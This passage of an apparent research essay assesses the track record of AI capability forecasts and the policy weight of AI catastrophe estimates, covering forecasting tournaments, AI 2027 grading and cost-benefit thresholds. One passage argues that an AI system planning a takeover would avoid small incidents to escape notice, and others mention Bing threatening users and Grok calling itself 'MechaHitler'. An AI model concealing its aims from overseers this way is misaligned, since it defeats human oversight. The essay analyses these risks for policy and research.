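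The participants were too cautious about some technologies but too optimistic about at least two others. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture at least 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but the machines captured 0.01 million.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. Yet individual forecasters failed to beat two naive rules, "no change" and "extend the current trend". The questions suited these rules, since many were about rare events that didn't happen or slow trends that continued. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts. There is weak evidence that the median beat "no change", but it didn't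 beat "extend the current trend".

The institute also checked whether accurate forecasters held particular views about long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. People therefore can't cite the superforecasters' general record as evidence that extinction is unlikely, or the benchmark results as evidence that it is likely. But the test could have missed a modest link, because only 38 questions had answers, many of them had nothing to do with AI, and the groups differed little in skill.

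More of the forecasts can be scored in 2030, including one on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

### Benchmarks that outran the forecasts

Newer forecasts have mostly been too low as well. FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) recalls joining the institute's expert panel in August 2025 and predicting a best FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most panellists expected. The best score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

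Todd also underestimated progress on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. He predicted a score of 23% by the end of 2026, again well above the average forecast, but AI reached 53% a year early. He gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend of the previous year would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is comparable to a rise from 10% to 20%, rather than from 10% to 12%.

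Forecasts about mathematical research were even less accurate. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems was about 2054. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve one by 2040. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters still put the chance of a solution that year at 5%. Todd notes that OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the Millennium Prize Problems that September.

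In a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the median expert predicted that METR's 80% time horizon would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, up from 1.5. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that METR measured 3.1 hours on 8 May, so most of the predicted rise had happened before the survey closed.

People who already expected fast progress did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores the forecasts of 421 people who answered a survey around the start of 2025. Half of them expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that these machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction.

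| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

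Even this group's forecasts for hacking and revenue were too low. Its members who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later. This supports the tournament's finding that short-term accuracy doesn't indicate who is right about the long term.

Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI's capabilities and earnings, and in this survey they overestimated how much the public would care. Both errors can lead a catastrophe model to underestimate risk, because dangerous systems may arrive earlier than forecast and public pressure for safeguards may arrive later.

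### *AI 2027* against events

The AI Futures Project has graded its own scenario, AI 2027, several times. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared each numerical prediction with what happened. In February 2026 they estimated that the world was moving at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, and in July they raised the estimate to about 75%.

The result depends on how the team averages. Averaging within each category first gives 58% to 66%. The 15 individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, which are higher because seven of the 15 concern computing power, which was mostly on schedule. The team prefers the lower figures and explains why, but the choice of method alone can move a predicted date by a year. An event due 24 months after publication would arrive after 41 months at a pace of 58% and after 29 months at 84%.

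The individual predictions varied widely in accuracy. The scenario predicted that the top score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%, a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, compared with a prediction of $18 billion. Todd points out that by September 2026 Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year, while the scenario had predicted $38 billion for the largest company.

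METR's time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the project's published graph, which contained an error. The 0.66 figure is the fair score for the forecast that readers saw, but 1.04 is more useful for judging the model.

Predictions about how AI systems behave are harder to grade because the scenario's wording left room for argument. The scenario predicted that deployed models would cause no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, unless users encouraged them. xAI's chatbot Grok later called itself "MechaHitler". The AI Futures Project is unsure whether this counts as a counterexample, since users had prompted some of the behaviour.

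In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead raised the estimated pace to between 70% and 90% (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). They also used three methods, based on time horizons, programmers' productivity and revenue, to forecast when a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones. They took the similar dates from all three as a somewhat encouraging sign that the forecast was robust.

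Less than three months later, METR's report on Anthropic cast doubt on the model. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took the report to imply that AI was already speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7, five months earlier than in the original scenario. Even with the most aggressive version of their August model, they had estimated the chance of this at less than 4%. All of them now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

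The agreement among the three methods was therefore weak evidence. The same few people had chosen the inputs for all three, and one surprise could affect every method. The team deserves credit for publishing the 4% figure and treating the result as a failure of the model. Still, the new forecast relies heavily on one report with many redactions, and the next measurement could change it again.

### Benchmarks and office work

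A benchmark can also be the wrong thing to forecast. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR-style time horizons with figures OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI. Extrapolating from the Epoch index, he estimates that by September 2026 the best models should have completed 27-hour tasks 80% of the time. In the companies' data, task length was about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

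Naam concludes that forecasters have greatly overestimated what AI can do in real research. The gap is probably too large for errors in his conversion to explain, but part of it may come from the 80% standard. If more than a fifth of the tasks that staff hand to AI are impossible or too vague for anyone to complete, no system can reach 80%. Anthropic may also be well ahead of both companies, and it has published less data.

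A modeller can correctly forecast a benchmark and still be wrong about when AI will take over research. A better test would be how much work companies hand over to AI without checking it, measured the same way every few months.

### Forecasts with longer deadlines

AI forecasters have had only a few years of results. Open Philanthropy commissioned a study of old forecasts to learn how forecasts of ten years or more turn out. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018) took 761 usable forecasts about technology, economics, population, energy, the environment and natural resources from 16 reports, including *The Limits to Growth*. Researchers could establish what had happened for 435 of the forecasts, and the final analysis used 423.

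A forecast counted as a success if the event came within 30% of the predicted time. For example, a ten-year forecast made in 1990 succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. By this standard, every forecasting method did better than an uninformed guess, and trend analysis did better than expert opinion. Economic forecasts were the least accurate. Predictions were as likely to be too early as too late.

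Surprisingly, forecasts of more than 20 years did no worse than ten-year forecasts. The scoring rule may partly explain this, because it allowed a 30-year forecast to be off by nine years in either direction and a ten-year forecast by only three. An earlier study by the same company, which covered only technology, found that long-range forecasts were less accurate than shorter ones. An uninformed guess is also easier to beat than a forecast of "no change" or a continued trend.

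The study gives some support to trend-based forecasts of AI capability but much less to catastrophe forecasts, since none of its six subjects was war or disaster. Mullins also failed to build a model that could predict which forecasts would succeed, so nobody can use the study to tell in advance which forecasts to trust.

### From capability to catastrophe

Trusting someone's forecasts of AI catastrophe because they predicted AI progress well assumes that the same skill carries over three times, each time to a subject with less data.

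| Premise | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| The forecaster predicted capabilities better than others did | Dozens of resolved questions |
| The skill extends to the harm that AI systems do | A few risk ratings and incidents |
| The skill extends to how companies, voters and governments respond | A handful of resolved forecasts, many of them wrong |
| The skill extends to whether a vast disaster ends in recovery or permanent loss of control | None |

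The Epoch survey contains a small test of the second premise. It asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the danger from its models in four areas. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for biological and similar weapons, and 65% for models acting on their own. All three ratings went up. The forecasts' Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 that anyone would get by saying 50% each time. Three questions can't show much, but these forecasters had done well on most of the benchmarks. (The fourth question, about persuasion, has no answer because OpenAI dropped the category.)

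The record on the third premise is worse. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Kokotajlo foresaw chatbots, models that write notes to themselves as they reason, and the size of the largest training run in 2024. He also expected a surge of AI propaganda and an internet split into ideological blocs, but neither happened on the scale he feared. *AI 2027* described China merging its AI laboratories by mid-2026, but they still compete. Nardo argues that politics will increasingly decide how AI turns out, and that nobody can forecast politics by extrapolating trends.

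Other fields give some reason for hope. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions, in which group forecasts generally matched how often events happened, though the exceptions included some of the most consequential subjects.

No data exist for the last premise, and good capability forecasts can't make up for that. The superforecasters gave Carlsmith's first step a higher probability than he did, yet multiplying their answers gave a total risk about 25 times lower than his. If their shared expectations about capability come true, both forecasting records will improve by a similar amount without resolving their disagreement about total risk. World3 had the same problem, since its scenarios agreed closely until some of them collapsed.

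Capability forecasts help people decide how much weight to give each estimate of catastrophe risk. Suppose a reader accepts the median expert's estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050, which are 1% if progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. If the reader considers the two scenarios equally likely, the overall chance is 3%. If new results raise the chance of rapid progress to 90%, the overall chance rises to 4.6%. The results justify that increase, but they don't show that the 5% estimate was right.

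Catastrophe estimates are also largely conditional, since they concern what would follow if dangerous systems existed. Conditional questions may need a separate skill. Alexander reports that AI forecasters now match the best humans on ordinary questions, but about a year earlier the institute had found them significantly worse on conditional ones. The institute is now testing them on the strategy game Freeciv. Researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what difference it makes, which they cannot do with real history.

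### What smaller disasters could show

Forecasts of smaller disasters could help fill the gap between forecasts of AI capability and forecasts of catastrophe. The median expert gave a 62% chance of an AI disaster by 2050 (at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage). According to the Forecasting Research Institute, experts thought that if one happened at all, there was a one-in-four chance it would come by 2031 and an even chance by 2035. Combined with the 62% estimate, this implies roughly a 16% chance by 2031 and 31% by 2035.

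A quiet period up to 2031 would therefore be weak evidence. The panel's figures give it an 84% chance, and a sceptic who put the chance of such a disaster at 2% would give a quiet period 98%. A disaster would be much more informative, because it would be eight times as likely on the panel's view as on the sceptic's.

Researchers could learn more from frequent, milder incidents by recording how often they grow into more damaging ones. Suppose that 20 AI incidents each reach $1 billion in damage and none reaches $10 billion. If the incidents are independent and equally likely to grow, the 95% upper confidence limit on the chance that such an incident reaches $10 billion is about 14%. With 60 such incidents, the limit falls to about 5%. Recording how often incidents grow from each level of damage to the next would replace part of the guesswork in the middle of Carlsmith's chain.

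The count would still not include the catastrophe at the end of the chain. Small accidents can be evidence about large ones because they may share a cause. But an AI system planning to take control would have a reason to avoid small incidents until it could succeed, so a record with few incidents would be misleading. Incident data can put limits on the risk of accidents and ordinary misuse, but they are much weaker evidence about the risk of deliberate deception.

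Carlsmith and the superforecasters disagree about responses to incidents, which are easier to study. After each serious incident, an auditor could record whether the same type of failure happened again at any company within a year. If repeats became rarer even as companies used more AI, Carlsmith's estimate for the later steps should come down. If repeats stayed common, the superforecasters' 5% for disempowerment would look too low.

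Forecasting questions about government responses need careful definitions. The median expert gave a 25% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, and 50% by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. This didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models, but some readers would call it the kind of intervention the question was about.

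### A test protocol

The failures of the collapse models suggest seven rules for testing an AI-risk model. The last column applies them to the claim that rapid AI progress will increase losses from cybercrime. This claim links AI capability to harm and can be checked against the loss figure the FBI publishes each year, although it is far from a claim about extinction.

| Rule | Failure it guards against | Cybercrime example |
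|---|---|---|
| Freeze the equations and code | Turchin published the PSI equations three years after the 2010 forecast | Publish both before the FBI reports losses for 2026 |
| Name the outcome and its source | Turchin and Korotayev chose their measures when the decade was nearly over | Total losses in the FBI's annual report |
| Set a naive baseline | "Return to the average" also predicted more unrest | Losses keep growing at their recent rate |
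| Give probabilities by date | The 2010 letter said only "likely" | For example, a 70% chance that 2028 losses exceed the baseline |
| Set an expiry date | The 2010 forecast came to cover two decades | The report on 2028 |
| Use an outside scorer | Turchin declared the 2017 forecast a success without mentioning the threshold for deaths | A group with no stake in the model |
| Keep testing after publication | The Task Force's model did worse after its test period | Score the frozen version every year |

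Forecasters can keep improving a model after one version has been frozen for scoring. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because he had lowered the time horizon he thought necessary from three years to one. This may well be an improvement, but the older version should still be scored alongside the new one. Otherwise, updates can keep every failed forecast from being counted.

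An outside scorer can also set the standard for future verdicts. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades an essay that predicted artificial general intelligence by 2027. It rates three major predictions as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to judge. It also lists the evidence that would reverse each verdict.

The baseline matters most in the cybercrime example. Reported losses rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025, about 27% a year. The table projects that growth rate forward and compares the results with the panel's median forecasts, in billions of dollars.

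| Year | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress | Growth of 27% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 25 | 31 | 27 |
| 2028 | 35 | 50 | 43 |
| 2031 | 46 | 70 | 87 |

By 2031, the naive rule's forecast of losses is higher than even the experts' forecast for rapid progress. If losses reached $80 billion that year, many people would take it as proof that AI had made crime worse, although losses would have grown more slowly than before. The test should therefore use 2028, when the experts' forecast for rapid progress is still above the naive rule's.

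The forecast also applies only if AI progress is rapid. The panel's rapid scenario describes AI in 2030, so the modeller needs an earlier sign of rapid progress, such as an 80% time horizon of at least eight hours on METR's tests by the end of 2027. If AI doesn't reach that mark, the test is void and the model gets no credit. If AI does reach it and losses in 2028 are below about $46 billion, the result is closer to the baseline than to the model's forecast and counts against the model.

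A single total could still mislead, because a recession or a change in how victims report crime could also change it. A stronger test would forecast growth in ten types of crime that AI should make easier, such as impersonating a relative with a cloned voice, and compare them with crimes that AI hardly affects. If growth sped up equally in both groups, AI would probably not be the cause. If the model gave each of the ten a 70% chance of growing faster than its old trend, at least seven would have to do so for the model's Brier score to beat that of a constant 50% forecast. With six the scores would tie, and with fewer the model's would be worse.

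## How much weight a catastrophe model should carry in decisions

The test based on cybercrime losses can't give a result before 2029, but governments are already deciding how to regulate AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of extinction risk should play no part in those decisions.

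### The case against using the numbers

Their first premise is that, in a liberal democracy, the state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that bans the open release of AI models because of a 10% risk of extinction therefore has to justify the 10% to the people the ban harms. It could appeal to past cases, to a theory or to a forecaster's judgement.

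Car insurers can estimate risk from past cases, and their estimates might vary by 20% depending on which drivers they count. Past cases are a rougher guide to wars and revolutions, and Narayanan and Kapoor think they are no guide at all to human extinction by AI. The reference classes compared earlier support their view, since the starting probabilities differed by a factor of more than ten thousand.

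A theory can make up for a lack of past cases if the system is purely physical. No asteroid has wiped out humanity, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. They can also use data from nuclear tests to estimate how big an impact would darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. Nobody has a comparable theory of what will be invented and how governments will respond.

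That leaves forecasters' judgements, which differ widely. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it at 0.12% or less.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no one can tell from a forecaster's record, however good, whether they exaggerate rare risks. They imagine one forecaster who always states the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the first forecaster would need about 100 million forecasts to score reliably better on a logarithmic rule, and about a trillion on the Brier score.

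This makes the problem look harder than it is, because a total score combines the few forecasts that matter with many that matter less. Suppose we check only the events that the second forecaster puts at 1%. Their true probabilities average half that, so about 10 of 2,000 such events would happen instead of 20. If the forecaster were right, there would be only about a 1% chance of 10 or fewer happening. Collecting 2,000 of these events would take about 200,000 forecasts, far fewer than 100 million. It is harder to know whether someone who is right about rare floods and coups would also be right about AI, and the sceptics' doubts about that seem justified.

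Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring rules inflate estimates. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns 0% to something that happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to aim high. But forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the average of their range. Someone who thinks a risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1% should report about 0.5%, which is also the figure a cost-benefit calculation needs.

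They conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development, because they expect such restrictions to increase the risk, and should choose policies that would help even if the risk is negligible. They don't object to forecasts of AI milestones, for which a track record is informative.

### Doing nothing also implies a probability

In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus replies that these conclusions also contain estimates, such as how much restrictions would increase the risk. One reader of the original essay similarly commented that people who distrust all the estimates can't be confident that restrictions would backfire, either.

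Mistakes are also easier to notice in numbers than in words like "negligible" and "worrying", as an example in the Metaculus reply unintentionally shows. It describes a sceptic who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a million and the chance of a crippling AI cyberattack at 1%. After such an attack, the sceptic raises the first figure to one in a thousand. These estimates are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of reaching one in a thousand already implies a risk of at least one in 100,000, ten times the original figure.

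In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, law professor Tokson (2024) objects that the political premise would invalidate a large share of existing law. Governments have acted on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without exact probabilities. He recommends "maximin", choosing the policy with the least bad worst case.

Maximin still depends on judgments of probability, since almost any policy has some conceivable disastrous outcome. Tokson applies it only to "nontrivial" risks, and someone has to decide which risks those are. Maximin also gives no clear answer if both options could end in disaster. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that confining powerful AI to a few companies would create single points of failure. If they are right, the worst case with such restrictions might be as bad as the worst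 case without them.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) warns that demanding strong evidence before acting has often served industries that wanted delay. A cancer doctor told Congress in 1965 that it should not act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer called climate science too uncertain to justify drastic action. The warnings proved right in both cases, but a fair test would also count warnings of harms that never happened.

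Casper and colleagues' better argument is the familiar one that a lack of disasters can be weak evidence of safety. The space shuttle Challenger launched successfully nine times before it broke apart in 1986. They would start with rules that produce evidence, because companies have little reason to volunteer it. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. The sceptics would find this proposal hard to reject, and they also support transparency rules.

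### When the expected loss exceeds the cost

A government can often make a decision without agreeing on a probability. On a cost-benefit view, it should act when

p × r × L > C

A measure is worthwhile if p, the probability of catastrophe without it, is higher than the break-even probability C/(r × L), where C is the cost of acting, r is the share of that risk the measure removes, and L is the loss from the catastrophe.

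In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) bases L on the roughly $10 million at which US agencies value a life. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth $100,000 a person, more than annual US GDP per person. The main calculation counts only people alive today, which avoids a problem that the sceptics compare to Pascal's wager. If extinction is infinitely bad because of everyone who would never be born, any probability above zero justifies any cost.

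The table uses Jones's $10 million and otherwise illustrative figures, in dollars per person over ten years.

| Measure | Cost | Risk removed | Benefit if p = 0.1% | If p = 1% | If p = 10% | Break-even p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audits and incident reports | 20 | 1% | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.02% |
| Large safety research programme | 5,000 | 10% | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 0.5% |
| Halt to frontier development | 100,000 | 50% | 5,000 | 50,000 | 500,000 | 2% |

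Someone whose estimate of 1% could be ten times too high or too low can still recommend the audits, which are worthwhile even at 0.1%. The research programme is worthwhile at 1% but not at 0.1%, and the halt is worthwhile only at 10%.

In principle, the government should use the average of the three possible probabilities, weighted by how likely each is to be right. If they are equally likely, the average is 3.7%, which justifies even the halt. If the 10% figure has a one-in-ten chance of being right and the other two share the rest equally, the average is 1.5% and the halt is no longer worthwhile. The decision therefore depends on the weight given to the highest estimate, and nobody has a good way to set that weight.

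Jones's full model is just as sensitive. It recommends spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years if the risk is 1%, and 8.3% if the risk is 0.5%. Jones also gives an approximation for the best share of GDP to spend, which with his standard settings is

s ≈ 0.5 × 120 × p − 0.2

The 0.5 is the share of the risk that spending could remove, the 120 is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption, and the 0.2 reflects how well spending works. At a risk of 0.1%, the result is 0.06 − 0.2, which is negative, so the best course is to spend nothing.

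When Jones varied his model's settings at random, the average recommended spending was over 8% of GDP. But he drew the risk uniformly from 0 to 2%, so only about one run in twenty had a risk of 0.1% or less. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) similarly finds that society should give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid even a 1% risk, which is still well above the lowest published estimates. That figure is for removing the risk entirely, which no known measure would do.

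The effect of a measure is at least as uncertain as the probability of catastrophe. If the audits removed one ten-thousandth of the risk instead of one hundredth, their break-even probability would rise to 2%, the same as for the halt. A measure that backfires has a negative r, so a higher p is a stronger reason to reject it. Narayanan and Kapoor believe most restrictions on who may build powerful AI would backfire, so proving to them that p is 10% would not persuade them to support those restrictions.

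Other measures would be worthwhile even if AI posed no risk of extinction. Hospitals with better computer security lose less to ordinary criminals, and screening orders for synthetic biology can stop terrorists who have had no help from a chatbot. *AI as Normal Technology* calls these "no regret" policies and includes whistleblower protection, early-warning systems and mandatory incident reports. It distinguishes them from policies such as encouraging open model releases, which would spread defensive tools but make a superintelligent system harder to contain.

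In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan set a higher bar for measures that act before harm has appeared, burden companies instead of wrongdoers, or bypass normal lawmaking. They admit that American governments have done little of the cheaper work they recommend. That weakens their case in practice, because this work can reduce risk only if governments do it.

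### Models beside experts

Governments have also had to decide how much to rely on models of political instability. The United States set up the Political Instability Task Force because its analysts had forecast instability in Iran, the Philippines and the Soviet Union so badly. Goldstone (2008), in *Using Quantitative and Qualitative Models to Forecast Instability*, advised officials to use the Task Force's model alongside expert judgement.

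Under his scheme, the model supplies a watch list for the whole world while experts study the countries that matter most to the United States. The two teams work separately, then compare results and look for the reason behind any disagreement. An expert who considers a high-risk country stable has to show that its finances are sound, its elites are united, or its opposition is weak, and that whatever keeps it stable will last.

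The Gambia shows why the last condition matters. The model kept predicting trouble there, but the country stayed a stable democracy from 1970 to 1994, partly because it earned so much from re-exports and smuggling. Senegal closed the border in 1993, and in January 1994 France halved the value of the currency used in neighbouring countries, which cut the smuggling income. The army seized power that July. An expert who had identified this income as a source of stability would have known to watch it.

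The experts could also correct the model. It rated Thailand as stable before the 2006 coup because its yearly data still described a full democracy. It correctly predicted instability in Iran, but not that this would be a crackdown by the clerics rather than a popular revolt. It also could not predict how many people would die.

Goldstone overstates how reliable a warning is when the two methods agree, because he ignores how rare onsets are. He reasons that if each method is right 80% of the time and they err independently, both will be wrong only 4% of the time, so a joint warning is 96% reliable. With a base rate of 1.9%, only about 24% of joint warnings would be correct, compared with 7% of warnings from one method alone. This is still a large improvement, but the errors are unlikely to be fully independent, since both methods look for weak states, divided elites and mobilized populations.

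AI forecasts are even harder to check against an independent source. The Task Force's model used data on infant mortality and neighbouring wars, which could surprise an expert. The inputs to Carlsmith's chain of probabilities are already expert judgements, so comparing its result with the opinions of AI experts adds little. Incident records and audits would be a better check.

### Warnings that change what happens

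Forecasts about AI can change the outcome they predict, because AI developers read them. Franzen (2026) reports in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies and countries to cooperate in pacing frontier AI days after Hubinger's public warning in September. If companies and countries do cooperate and nothing terrible happens by 2036, it will be hard to tell whether the warnings were wrong or helped prevent a catastrophe.

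When several partial democracies stayed calmer than the model predicted, Goldstone thought foreign intervention was the likely reason, for example in Liberia and Côte d'Ivoire. If a model gives each of 20 countries a 40% chance of civil war, and outsiders intervene in ten of them and cut the risk there to 10%, there will be five wars on average instead of eight. The model will then seem to overestimate the risk. Scoring only the ten countries that got no help would be fairer, unless outsiders chose to help the ten in most danger. But someone who defends a model by looking for interventions only after a forecast has failed will usually find one.

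A warning can also make the catastrophe more likely. A forecast that a bank will fail may start a run on it, and a government that expects a rival to build decisive AI within two years may skip safety tests to build it first. If a warning leads to safety work that removes 20% of the risk and a race that raises the remaining risk by 30%, the total risk rises by 4%.

Marcus (2026) argues in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that a decade of talk about doom has mainly made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful, because each warning advertises how powerful the technology is. Such talk may have attracted some investors, but Marcus doesn't try to separate its effect from that of better products and fast-growing revenue. Researchers could compare funding after prominent warnings with funding after major model releases.

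Forecasters can allow for people's reactions by making a forecast conditional on something others can check and giving a probability for both cases. "If nothing changes" is a poor condition because something always does, and Turchin's 2010 forecast, with its escape clause about inequality, had this weakness. A forecaster might instead put the chance of a major AI disaster by 2030 at 30% if no large country requires safety tests by the end of 2027, and at 15% if one does. One of these forecasts will apply whatever governments do. The forecaster should also say how likely each case is, because otherwise they could attach the alarming number to a case they don't expect to happen.

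The benefit of testing may differ from the gap between 30% and 15%. Governments are more likely to require tests after a near miss, when the danger is already high, so disasters could be more common where tests are required even if the tests prevent some of them. The decision rule depends on the effect of the policy itself, which is harder to estimate.

Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that AI has no obvious "no action" baseline. Astronomers can calculate the risk from an asteroid that nobody tries to deflect, but companies make AI systems more controllable simply to sell them. A forecaster could instead list the laws and safety practices in force on a given date and estimate the risk if they stay the same.

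### Three uses of an AI risk model

Of the uses of a catastrophe model, finding the assumptions that matter requires the least validation. The steps have to follow logically and the input ranges have to be plausible, but the model can serve this purpose even if its final probability is badly wrong. Carlsmith and the superforecasters disagree most about the step from a huge disaster to permanent disempowerment, so research on that step is worth more than another estimate of when AI will arrive. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) accepts modelling and simulation as evidence for policy, including stress tests of how AI might behave in untried situations. But as with the recalibration of World3, changing a model's inputs can't reveal a mechanism that its builder left out.

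A model used to rank dangers has to get their relative probabilities roughly right. One that puts cyberattacks at 4%, engineered pandemics at 2% and loss of control at 1% gives the right order even if every figure is ten times too high. But if it underestimates only loss of control, by a factor of five, the true figure is 5% and loss of control should rank first. Researchers could test a ranking each year by checking whether higher-ranked dangers produced more serious incidents than lower-ranked ones. This would work for fraud and hacking, but not for an AI takeover that gives no warning.

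Stating a probability demands the most of a model, because the number itself has to be right. The model would have to be well calibrated on events close to the one it forecasts, and stay well calibrated after publication as conditions changed. No model of AI catastrophe has come near this standard, so a government should compare a range of estimates with a measure's break-even probability. Carlsmith's estimate is 5%, and the superforecasters' are 1% (direct) and 0.2% (step by step). If we set aside that these estimates run to 2070, all three justify the audits in the table, the 5% and 1% estimates justify the research programme, and only the 5% estimate justifies the halt.
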